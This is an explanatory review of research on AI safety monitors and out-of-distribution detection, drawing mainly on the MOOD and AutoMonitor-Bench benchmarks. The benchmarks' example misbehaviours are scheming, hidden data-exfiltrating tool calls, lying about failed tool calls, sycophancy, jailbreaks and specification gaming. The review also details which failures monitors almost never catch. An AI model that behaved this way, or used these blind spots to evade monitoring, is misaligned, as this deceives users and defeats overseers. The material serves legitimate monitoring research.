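# Can narrowly trained safety monitors stay sensitive to misbehavior they were never shown?

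## Safety monitors, distance scores and features lost in training

A safety monitor is a system that reads an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activations and flags unsafe behavior. Companies that deploy large language models run monitors alongside them because it is very hard to train a model to behave well in every situation, and often easier to catch bad behavior as it happens. Many monitors are guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. These are language models that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller labeled dataset) to label conversations safe or unsafe. Other monitors are activation probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal activations of a model whose weights stay fixed. When a monitor flags a response, the developer can block it or send the conversation to a person for review.

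A monitor learns from examples, and its developers can only supply examples of failures they have thought of. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife, which was not an obvious harm to anticipate. Jailbreaks, the prompts people write to get around a model's safety training, keep changing, and a defense against one often fails against the next. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a monitor can miss a new failure. In the example, every function call (a request from the assistant to an outside program) in a guard model's training data succeeds, and all these conversations are labeled "safe". In deployment a call fails, and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model has learned to associate function calls with safe conversations, so it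 does not flag this one.

### Two questions about a conversation

A guard model's score is meant to indicate whether an input is safe. Feng and colleagues, whose MOOD benchmark tests guard models on kinds of misbehavior withheld from their training, separate this from the question of whether the input is familiar. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector addresses that second question by scoring how unlike the training data an input is. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution.

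An unsafe conversation can be familiar, as when someone bluntly asks in English for help with a crime. A detector fitted to English conversations may also rate a harmless chat in Swahili as very unfamiliar, and one of the detectors that Feng and colleagues tried flagged nearly every such chat. Unfamiliarity is therefore a reason to review a conversation, but it doesn't establish that the conversation is unsafe. Measuring it is useful when a conversation is both unsafe and unfamiliar, because the guard model is then extrapolating from labels that never covered anything similar. Feng and colleagues propose combining the safety and unfamiliarity scores. Developers can then review the harmless conversations that are flagged and add them to the training data, so that they no longer count as unfamiliar.

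### Distances between representations

Raw text or pixels are a poor guide to whether two inputs are meaningfully alike, so detectors usually compare representations, the vectors of internal features that a network computes from its inputs. In a guard model, the representation can be the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the safe-or-unsafe output. A representation-distance detector scores an input by how far its representation lies from those of the training data and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, set that threshold using only familiar data, typically so that 95% of it falls below the threshold. This requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs, which makes the method useful to someone worried about failures that nobody has listed.

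Two distances dominate the literature. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a representation $z$ lies from the training mean $\mu$, in units of the training data's spread in each direction:

$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu) = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training representations. The right-hand form is easier to read. Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training data along one of its principal directions, and $y_i$ is the new input's deviation along that direction. A deviation of two units counts much more where the training data hardly vary than where they vary widely. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) uses this form to study text classifiers. For a classifier with several classes, the usual version computes the distance to each class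 mean and keeps the smallest.

The nearest-neighbor distance assumes nothing about the shape of the training data. Sun and colleagues scale every representation to length one and take the straight-line distance from the new input to its $k$-th closest training example, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They list as one advantage that the method avoids inverting $\Sigma$, which can be numerically unstable. The method also does not rescale the directions.

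### Reading the metrics

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For an OOD detector, positive cases are unfamiliar inputs and negative cases are familiar ones. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use in practice.

Papers define FPR@95 in two ways, depending on which class they count as positive. Sun and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as positive. Their threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs pass, and FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that also pass. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, count OOD inputs as positive. Their threshold flags 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. Lower is better either way, but the numbers are not interchangeable. Podolskiy and colleagues report both for the same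 detector and data. For an older text network on a set of requests to a dialog system, FPR@95 was 31.2% with OOD as positive and 50.7% with in-distribution as positive. From here on, FPR@95 takes OOD as positive unless stated otherwise.

Neither metric says much about a monitor that reads every conversation on a busy service. With a million harmless conversations a day, a false positive rate of 20% means 200,000 false alarms. Feng and colleagues start from the false alarms instead. They choose the threshold $t$ so that only 1% of safe, in-distribution conversations score above it, and then report recall, the share of unsafe conversations that do:

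$$P(S(x) > t \mid \text{safe, in-distribution}) = 0.01, \qquad \text{recall} = P(S(x) > t \mid \text{unsafe})$$

The 1% covers familiar safe conversations only. A monitor can keep to it exactly and still flag every harmless chat in a new language.

### A small example

For example, a representation might have two independent features, with variances of 4 and 0.25 in the training data. If a new input differs from the mean by 2 in each feature, its squared Mahalanobis distance is $2^2/4 + 2^2/0.25 = 1 + 16 = 17$. If the features are normally distributed, only about one in 5,000 inputs from the training distribution lies that far out, so the detector can easily flag the new one. The second feature contributes 16 of the 17 because it hardly varies in training.

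Now suppose the second feature does not help predict the labels, and training erases it so that every input has the same value there. Only the first term remains, and the distance falls to 1. About a third of familiar inputs lie at least that far from the mean. A better score cannot fix this, because the representation no longer contains the information.

If training instead shrinks the second feature a hundredfold, the new input's deviation drops from 2 to 0.02. The spread of the training data shrinks by the same factor, so the variance drops from 0.25 to 0.000025. The second term is $0.0004/0.000025$, which is still 16, and the distance is still 17. The shrinking cancels out because Mahalanobis distance measures deviation relative to spread.

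It cancels in theory, but dividing by tiny variances magnifies any error in estimating them. Practitioners therefore commonly add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to all the variances first, replacing $\Sigma^{-1}$ with $(\Sigma + \varepsilon I)^{-1}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, for example, the second term becomes $0.0004/0.010025$, or about 0.04.

| Second feature | Constant added | First term | Second term | Squared distance |
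|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | none | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Erased | none | 1 | gone | 1 |
| Shrunk a hundredfold | none | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Intact | 0.01 | 1.00 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| Shrunk a hundredfold | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

The constant barely changes the intact feature's contribution to the distance score but nearly eliminates the shrunken one's, because 0.01 is small next to 0.25 and four hundred times as large as 0.000025. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that a shrunken direction adds at most its squared deviation divided by $\varepsilon$, however small its variance. A nearest-neighbor detector doesn't need the constant, but it does no better. It uses straight-line distance, and the input's straight-line deviation from the mean falls from 2.83 to 2.00 whether training erases the second feature or only shrinks it.

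### Erased, attenuated or ignored

A detector may therefore miss a new failure for three different reasons. The feature that would reveal the failure may be erased, leaving no trace in the representation. It may be attenuated, so that it is still present but too small to affect the score much. Or it may be ignored, meaning that it is present at a substantial size but the score does not depend on it.

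The last condition can fail even when the representation is undamaged. A guard model's output layer may give the feature no weight. A distance score can also hide a deviation in a few features among the ordinary variation of many others. Suppose the two features from the example are part of a representation with 512 independent, normally distributed dimensions. The squared distance of a familiar input now averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An input that deviates as before in two dimensions and is ordinary in the other 510 averages 527. A deviation that was a one-in-5,000 event in the two-feature example now raises the average by only about half a standard deviation, even though both features are intact.

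Experiments on image classifiers suggest that these distinctions matter in practice. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested whether networks suppress irrelevant information or just ignore it. They generated images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colors, trained networks to classify one of these properties, then froze the networks and trained a simple linear classifier to read the other properties off the activations. The irrelevant properties were harder to read than in an untrained network, but the linear classifier still beat chance, so training had attenuated the information without removing it. This is less reassuring for OOD detection than it looks, because the linear classifier was trained with labels for the property it had to read, and a detector of unforeseen failures has no such labels.

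Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, studied a situation closer to a detector's. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and split its 512-dimensional representation by variance. The nine directions with the most variance were enough to classify the photographs with 94.1% accuracy, while the other 503 gave 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%. Yet the 503 minor directions were better for telling the photographs from pictures of house numbers, which the network had not been trained on. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 94.05% on those directions and 88.09% on the nine main ones.

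So supervised training doesn't always erase features. But a network needs many features to distinguish the classes in CIFAR-10, which range from airplanes to frogs, while a monitor trained on a few kinds of misbehavior may need far fewer.

### The claim under test and the proposed remedies

The claim is that narrow training, on examples that cover only some kinds of misbehavior or only one kind of input, removes from a monitor's representation the features that would distinguish a new failure, so distance scores computed on that representation miss it. The underlying problem is feature collapse, in which the network maps inputs that differ in ways irrelevant to the label onto nearly the same representation. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) show this in two dimensions. They train a network to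 separate two clouds of points, then feed it a regular grid of points covering the surrounding plane. The network squashes the grid onto a line, and a point that was far from both clouds lands on top of one of them.

Yang and colleagues use a linear model to explain why training tends to discard features unrelated to the label. Let an input be $x = y\,a + s$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$), $a$ is the direction that carries it, and $s$ is everything unrelated to it. The model computes $z = Ax$, and training penalizes large weights. Keeping any direction perpendicular to $a$ adds to the penalty without improving the prediction, so the best $A$ removes those directions entirely. A new input that differs from a familiar one only in those directions therefore gets the same representation.

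In an earlier paper, *Domain Feature Collapse*, the same group (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) make the claim in its strongest form. They prove that a classifier trained on one kind of image, and compressed as far as its labels allow, keeps exactly zero information about what kind of image it is given. The proof holds for that idealized limit. They also concede that their experiments measure detection and not information, so a poor score could mean either that the features were erased or that they are still present and the detector ignored them.

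The claim starts out weaker for language models, because fine-tuning begins from a network that already has many features, and because nobody can identify the coordinate for "the assistant is lying about a failed function call" the way one can name the color of a square. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's internal representations can collapse distinctions irrelevant to its training set. They offer this to explain a plot in which new failures lay close to the training data, but they do not test it separately.

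Most proposed remedies try to prevent features from being lost in training. One group of methods makes the network roughly preserve distances by imposing a bi-Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the network can shrink or stretch the gap between two inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, survey several such methods and rate some among the best OOD detectors, even though they take little compute. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, argue that a very simple score is enough once the representation is well structured. Yang and colleagues' 2025 paper leaves the narrow classifier unchanged and adds a second detector that uses the features of a broadly pretrained network. Their 2026 paper instead uses the pretrained network as a teacher, training the classifier to predict the parts of the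 teacher's features that aren't needed to predict the class labels. If the monitor's representation still contains the missing feature and the score merely ignores it, a better score may be enough, and would take less work than retraining the monitor.

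## Guard models tested on seven withheld kinds of misbehavior

In MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), Feng and colleagues test guard models on misbehavior absent from their training. Commercial guard models are poorly suited to this test because their developers train them on vast safety datasets, which makes it hard to find a failure that is certainly new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set of conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of misbehavior excluded from that set.

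### What the guard models learn from

The prompts in the training set come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected to teach models to be helpful and harmless. One unsafe conversation in the matching test set is an example of familiar misbehavior. The user asks in which countries people are less intelligent, and the assistant hedges and then lists countries by average IQ score.

Each guard model starts as a pretrained model from one of two open-weight families, Google's Gemma 2 or Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Feng and colleagues fine-tune it with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. The withheld kinds of misbehavior look like this:

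| Withheld kind | An example from the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The user asks in a simple letter-substitution code how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, and the assistant answers |
| Missing tools | A call to create a playlist returns an error, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready |
| Hidden tool calls | Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant first emails out the user's profile and chat log without saying so |
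| Insecure code | The assistant completes a web app with a database query into which an attacker can insert commands |
| Scheming | In a visible scratchpad the assistant plans to get an angry driver hurt, then kindly suggests a walk along the road shoulder |
| Extreme sycophancy | The user boasts of 13 murders, and the assistant praises the user's boldness |
| Controlling | Asked how to return an item without a receipt, the assistant coaches the user to exaggerate and make a scene |

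To check that the training data lacked these behaviors, Feng and colleagues gave a language model a description of each one and had it judge which conversations matched. In every test set, at least 92.8% of conversations matched the description of the behavior being tested. In the guard models' training set, fewer than 3% of conversations matched any one description, except the description of controlling behavior, which 7.8% matched. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these training-set matches to errors by the judge. The test conversations also overlap with the training data in length and reading level, so a monitor can't pick them out by those features.

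The audit covers only the fine-tuning data. Gemma's and Qwen's pretraining data almost certainly included examples of insecure code and flattery. The benchmark therefore tests whether a guard model still uses what its base model learned in pretraining, and provides less evidence about misbehavior that is new to the base model too.

### Adding the two scores

For the Mahalanobis detector, Feng and colleagues take the guard model's last-layer activations at the final token of each safe training conversation and fit a single normal distribution to them. Unsafe training conversations play no part in the fit. A new conversation's OOD score is its Mahalanobis distance from that distribution, and a weighted sum combines it with the guard model's score:

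$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ must be chosen carefully because the distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's logits (its raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities) are much smaller. Feng and colleagues pick the largest $\lambda$ that does not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, at the threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. Tuning $\lambda$ on the withheld failures would defeat the purpose of the benchmark. When they use two OOD detectors, they average the normalized scores first.

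This keeps the test fair, but it also means that a detector's weight, $\lambda$, depends on how much the detector helps on familiar data. If a detector rates familiar unsafe conversations as no more unusual than familiar safe ones, its score only adds noise on that data, and the rule will keep $\lambda$ small even if the detector is very good at spotting new things.

### What the monitors caught

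The table gives the main results for Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters, as percentages of unsafe conversations caught. The last row is recalculated from the rows above it.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
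| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Published average | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven withheld kinds | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations as one of eight test sets. Without that set, the guard model catches 31.3% of the withheld misbehavior and the best combination catches 39.2%. The gain from OOD detection is slightly larger (about 8 points instead of 7), but both catch rates are well below the published averages.

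The guard model's recall also varies widely between kinds of misbehavior, which the averages don't show. It does fairly well on controlling, which is also the kind with the most matches in its training data, and moderately well on sycophancy, jailbreaks and scheming. It catches almost no tool-call deception or insecure code. Its recall on insecure code is 0.0%, below the 1% that random flagging would achieve at this threshold, so it evidently scores the insecure code as safer than some harmless chats. Adding Mahalanobis distance raises recall on insecure code to 1.8%, still close to random flagging. No method in the main results reaches 20% on either tool-call deception or insecure code.

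The benchmark's online leaderboard, *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, reports higher figures for missing tools than the paper does, at 17.4% rather than 2.7% with Mahalanobis distance and 6.6% rather than 0.7% with both detectors. The other results for those two methods agree to within rounding, so one of the two sources is probably wrong or out of date on this set. The discrepancy affects the ranking, because Mahalanobis distance alone is marginally ahead of the two detectors together on the leaderboard. It matters less for safety, since about five in six of these deceptions go unflagged even at 17.4%.

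How much the detector helps also depends on how many false alarms a developer will accept. In an appendix table that varies the threshold, adding Mahalanobis distance raises average recall from 44.1% to 56.3% when 2% of familiar safe conversations raise an alarm. At 0.5%, the stricter setting a busy service would want, it raises recall only from 33.7% to 34.9%. At 1%, the same table gives 43.1% for Mahalanobis distance and 44.8% for both detectors. These are slightly below the main results, possibly because of a copying error. The other 1% figures in this section come from the main results and the per-model tables that agree with them.

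### Perplexity, ensembles and a model without safety labels

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a single token (a word or part of a word), it is one divided by the probability the model gave that token, so a token given a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 5. Feng and colleagues fine-tune a separate language model to predict the safe training conversations, run it over each new conversation, and use the average perplexity per token as the OOD score.

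Perplexity works best when the unusual text is spread across the whole reply, as it is with flattery. It raises recall on sycophancy from 49.9% to 58.6%, more than Mahalanobis distance does. A lie about a tool call can be too short to change the average much. If a 300-token conversation has an average perplexity of 5, and ten of those tokens jump to 50, the average rises only to 6.5, and harmless conversations could easily differ from one another by that much. Perplexity lowers recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%. Adding it to the Mahalanobis detector undoes most of that detector's small gains on tool calls and insecure code, so the combination with the best average performance is the wrong choice for someone worried about those failures.

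Feng and colleagues also try to detect unfamiliar inputs with an ensemble of five guard models, taking the highest of the five scores. They hope the models will disagree about anything the training data left open, so that at least one flags it. On Gemma 2 9B, average recall fell from 38.8% to 37.1% because the five models' outputs were highly correlated. On Qwen2.5 7B, it rose slightly, from 32.0% to 33.5%. The correlation is perhaps not surprising, since the five models have the same pretrained base and the same labels. If all five have learned to associate function calls with safe conversations, even the highest score can be low when misbehavior involves function calls.

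They also tested a model tuned only to follow instructions, without the narrow safety labels. They gave it a written constitution and had it score each conversation's compliance from 0 to 100. It caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, more than any other method in the main results. Its average was only 18.2% because it occasionally gave very low scores to harmless familiar conversations, which forced the alarm threshold to an extreme. The same procedure with five other base models caught nothing. Training on narrow labels may have made the guard model worse at catching hidden tool calls, but the evidence comes from only one base model.

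### The safe-unsafe axis

To see why Mahalanobis distance helps more on some test sets than others, Feng and colleagues examined the activations of their largest Qwen guard model, which has 32 billion parameters. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and plotted 200 conversations from each test set along the leading directions. The familiar conversations fell mostly along a single line, which they call the safe-unsafe axis. Sycophancy and controlling also fell along this line, while tool-call deception and insecure code lay far from it.

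They think the sets near the axis already look familiar to the model, so the distance score adds little there, while the sets far from the axis improve the most. They say feature collapse makes many withheld conversations resemble the training data.

The improvements in this argument are relative ones. Recall on insecure code went from 0.0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain that still leaves nearly all the insecure code unflagged. It is just as reasonable to ask how much of what the guard model missed the combined monitor then caught. For the same model, that gives a very different ranking:

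| Test set | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | Net gain as a share of the guard's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 86.3% | 92.5% | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 32.0% | 54.2% | 33% |
| Scheming | 24.8% | 43.4% | 25% |
| Sycophancy | 55.7% | 62.2% | 15% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 3.2% | 3% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 3.6% | 3% |
| Hidden tool calls | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The Controlling set, which lies on the axis, now comes first, and the three sets farthest from the axis come last. So a developer can't use distance from the axis in the plot to predict which failures the monitor will catch.

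Feature collapse doesn't easily explain the worst misses. In the plot, tool-call deception and insecure code sit apart from the familiar conversations. If the model had mapped these two sets onto familiar conversations, the plot would show them mixed together. Fine-tuning therefore preserved something that distinguishes these sets, but the combined monitor still lets through nearly all the examples in them.

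One possible reason is that a low score from the guard model cancels a high score from the detector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the alarm threshold is 4. A conversation at a distance of 90 gets 4.5 points from the detector. If the guard model is undecided and gives it a logit of 0, the monitor flags it. If the guard model is confident that the conversation is safe and gives it a logit of −3, the total is 1.5 and the monitor doesn't flag it. The guard model seems to be confident about insecure code and tool calls, so this could account for much of the failure.

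Alternatively, the Mahalanobis distance may discount the deviation because the training data vary widely in the same directions. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) proposes this as one reason detectors miss some image artifacts that look nothing like the training data, since the artifacts' colors shift the representation along such directions. A PCA plot shows the directions of greatest variation, so a set can look far away there and still have an unremarkable distance score. Whether this happened in MOOD depends on how widely the safe training conversations vary along the plotted directions, which a plot of test conversations doesn't establish.

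The plot is also weak evidence of collapse for the sets that do lie on the axis, because it leaves out the many directions in which activations vary little. In image models, those directions are often the informative ones. Kamoi and Kobayashi studied a network in which the minor directions made the better detector, and unfamiliar pictures were more spread out than familiar ones even along directions that explained almost none of the variance. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) found something similar in medical images, using pretrained networks without fine-tuning. They trained a small autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) on familiar features and measured its reconstruction errors. In one comparison of tissue images, the ratio of average squared error on unfamiliar images to that on familiar ones was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance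 directions as in the high-variance ones. Scoring the errors by Mahalanobis distance instead of plain length raised the average AUROC across five tests from 81.6% to 86.0%.

Sycophantic conversations could therefore overlap with familiar ones in the PCA plot and still differ clearly in a direction the plot omits. A more direct test would train a linear classifier to distinguish sycophantic replies from ordinary safe ones, once on the pretrained model's activations and once on the guard model's. A sharp drop in accuracy after fine-tuning would be evidence of lost features, whereas overlap in a PCA plot could occur with or without such a drop.

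### Why the fine-tuned activations work better

Feng and colleagues found that, on Gemma 2 9B, the guard model's activations were better for detecting withheld kinds of misbehavior than the pretrained model's. If fine-tuning erased the features that would reveal new failures, the pretrained model should have done better, because it still has them. With activations from the last token, the combined monitor's average recall was 44.8% using the guard model's activations and 39.4% using the pretrained model's. The guard model without any detector gets 38.8%, so the pretrained features added almost nothing. The guard model's activations did much better on jailbreaks (64.7% against 50.0%) and scheming (47.7% against 37.3%), and also did better on hidden tool calls (8.5% against 1.8%).

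The guard model's advantage over the pretrained model nearly disappears when activations from all tokens are used. When Feng and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens, both models scored 39.3%. When they instead took the largest value of each activation across tokens, the guard model scored 40.6% and the pretrained model 40.0%. Fine-tuning seems to have made the last token much more useful and left the others about the same.

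Feng and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the guard model's output layer reads the last token, so training concentrates information about safety there. The second is that each token in this kind of language model can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last token has access to the whole conversation. But the second reason applies equally to the pretrained model, so only the first can explain why the guard model differs from it.

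Other explanations are possible, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. For example, fine-tuning may reduce variation in topic and style that is unrelated to safety. Safety-relevant deviations would then stand out more, even if the model had also lost some useful features.

The detector may also be partly repeating the guard model's own judgment. Because Feng and colleagues fit the distribution to safe conversations only, anything the guard model represents as somewhat unsafe will tend to lie far from it. A jailbreak whose guard score falls just below the alarm threshold could therefore cross it once the distance is counted. That would be useful, but it would have little to do with recognizing unfamiliar inputs, and it would not help detect insecure code that the guard model represents as safe.

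The rule for choosing $\lambda$ may also matter. There is no particular reason to expect pretrained activations to place familiar unsafe conversations farther out than familiar safe ones. If they don't, the rule gives the pretrained detector a very small weight, and the combined monitor behaves almost exactly like the guard model alone. The results seem consistent with this. The combined monitor scored 37.3% on scheming against the guard model's 37.1%, and both scored 0.6% on missing tools. Comparing the two detectors without the guard model, each at its own 1% threshold, would show whether the pretrained features are worse or whether the rule gave them too little weight.

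Under any of these explanations, the guard model could have lost many features and still scored better, so the comparison does not refute feature collapse. But the comparison is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which fine-tuning spoils a good detector that a developer could recover by returning to the original model.

### Larger models and more varied training data

Larger guard models generally do better. In the Qwen family, average recall for the guard model alone rises from 29.3% at 1.5 billion parameters to 32.0% at 7 billion and 36.0% at 32 billion. Adding Mahalanobis distance raises these figures to 34.1%, 38.4% and 43.6%. With both detectors, the smallest Qwen model reaches 36.7%, slightly more than the 32-billion-parameter model alone. It also has higher recall when the familiar conversations are excluded, at 29.9% against 28.5%.

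Results are less consistent in the Gemma family, where average recall with both detectors falls from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues used the same training settings for every size and suspect that the largest model needed different ones. All six guard models, whatever their size, catch 0.0% of insecure code, the category where they are weakest.

The training set is arguably narrower than those used for real guard models, which may cover many more kinds of failure. To test whether this mattered, Feng and colleagues added withheld sets back into the training data. They had to account for similarities between some of the seven sets. For example, training on hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, but this shows transfer between two kinds of tool misuse and is little evidence about broad training in general.

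They therefore compared two ways of using the same extra data. For the "union", they trained a separate guard model with each of the other six sets and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six models flagged it. For "all-but-one", they trained a single guard model on all six sets together. Both benefit from similar sets, but only the second can learn something from the mixture that no single set teaches. The results for Gemma 2 9B, again as percentages caught, were:

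| Test set | Original training set | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The all-but-one mixture clearly helps on scheming and hidden tool calls. On the other kinds of misbehavior, it performs about as well as the union or worse. Feng and colleagues conclude that diversity helps with some failures but not reliably, and results from the other base models support this. All six improve on scheming, but on missing tools the largest Qwen model drops from 27.8% with the union to 7.3% with the mixture.

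The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mixture. Each of the six models in the union is allowed 1% false alarms, so together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the single model must stay at 1%. All-but-one training averages 51.8% over the seven sets, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both OOD detectors. The 51.8% overstates what a developer would gain against something really new, because it benefits from the resemblance between sets. Still, for failures that resemble known ones, collecting more examples looks like the better approach. Neither approach exceeds 2% for insecure code.

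### False alarms in Swahili

Feng and colleagues measured false alarms on safe conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added. The instruction-tuned model offers a better tradeoff between recall and false alarms. When Feng and colleagues asked it how certain it was about each conversation and added that uncertainty to the guard score, average recall rose to 41.2% and only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations were flagged.

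The 98.4% figure is bad news for anyone deploying the detector, but it also shows that feature collapse was incomplete, because narrow training did not erase everything irrelevant to the label. The training data contained almost no Swahili, and the labels did not reward the guard model for representing language. Yet its activations place Swahili so far from the training data that the distance overrides the guard model's own verdict almost every time. Language is a conspicuous property that affects every token of a reply, though, and a lie about one failed tool call may change the activations much less.

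The false alarms were easy to reduce. Feng and colleagues added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector, without retraining the guard model. The false positive rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

It may seem odd that 20 examples can do so much. The reason is that they stretch the fitted distribution in the direction in which Swahili differs from English. If the average Swahili conversation lies at a squared distance $m$ from the mean, and Swahili makes up a small share $p$ of the new fitting data, the contribution of that shared difference falls roughly as follows:

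$$m \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{m}{1 + p\,m} \;<\; \frac{1}{p}$$

Suppose a detector is fitted on 10,000 examples, 20 of them in Swahili, so $p$ is 0.002. With those 20 included, an $m$ of 10,000 drops to about 476. If ordinary variation adds 3,600 to the squared distance, as it would for a familiar conversation at a distance of 60, the total distance falls from about 117 to about 64, close to the familiar conversation's 60.

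This works only because Swahili conversations differ from the training data in a shared way. Twenty harmless examples that were each unusual in a different way would do much less to prevent a false alarm on the next unusual one. Someone also has to notice the false alarms, recognize what they have in common, and check that the examples are harmless. A developer would have to repeat this for every new language, product feature or type of user, and reviewers would get many false alarms each time until the fix was in place.

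A less obvious drawback of the repair is that the detector also treats unsafe Swahili conversations as more familiar. Judging them then falls mostly to the guard model, which has practically no labeled examples in Swahili. The unchanged recall of 44.8% doesn't measure this effect, because the benchmark's Swahili set contains only safe conversations.

Some of the trouble may come from using the guard model's activations at all. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called T3 that also learns only from safe text and flags whatever deviates from it. The paper reports that a single version trained only on English works in more than 14 languages without retraining. T3 measures deviation in what the paper calls a semantic space, presumably one where a sentence and its translation lie close together, so a change of language alone would not count as a deviation.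 But T3 learns what acceptable *prompts* look like, and in the missing-tools conversations the prompt is acceptable and the lie is in the assistant's reply.

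## Fine-tuned monitors and activation probes under distribution shift

Like MOOD's guard models, other fine-tuned monitors and some activation probes miss unfamiliar misbehavior, though other probes perform well on data unlike their training set. Probes help narrow down the cause because training one does not change the activations it reads. If a probe misses a new attack, feature collapse during the probe's training cannot be the reason.

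### Fine-tuning on misbehavior that is easy to collect

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked in *AutoMonitor-Bench* whether training a monitor on easily collected misbehavior makes it better at catching subtler kinds. Their test set has 3,010 samples, made up of 1,505 examples of misbehavior, each paired with a harmless response. The examples include safety and permission violations, such as harmful answers and insecure code. They also include sycophancy and bias, where a hint in the prompt leads a model to a wrong answer after it had answered correctly without the hint. In other examples, which test for specification gaming, the model exploits a loophole in how a task is checked, such as by inventing academic references because the prompt mentions that nobody verifies them.

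The miss rate is the share of misbehavior that the monitor passes as harmless, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor could get a miss rate of zero by flagging every response. Across 22 off-the-shelf language models used as monitors, the two rates correlated at −0.54, so the models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms.

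Yang, Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 153,581 samples of safety violations and sycophancy, with no specification gaming. They also trained versions on single parts of the data. Each cell below gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate, in percent.

| Test set | Before fine-tuning | Trained on code violations only | Trained on all 153,581 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations, code | 59 / 29 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 2 |
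| Safety violations, answers | 17 / 51 | 27 / 39 | 12 / 17 |
| Sycophancy, answers | 54 / 5 | 57 / 2 | 17 / 16 |
| Sycophancy, reasoning | 62 / 6 | 69 / 0 | 17 / 25 |
| Specification gaming, code | 49 / 35 | 86 / 6 | 70 / 7 |
| Specification gaming, answers | 33 / 11 | 47 / 0 | 35 / 2 |

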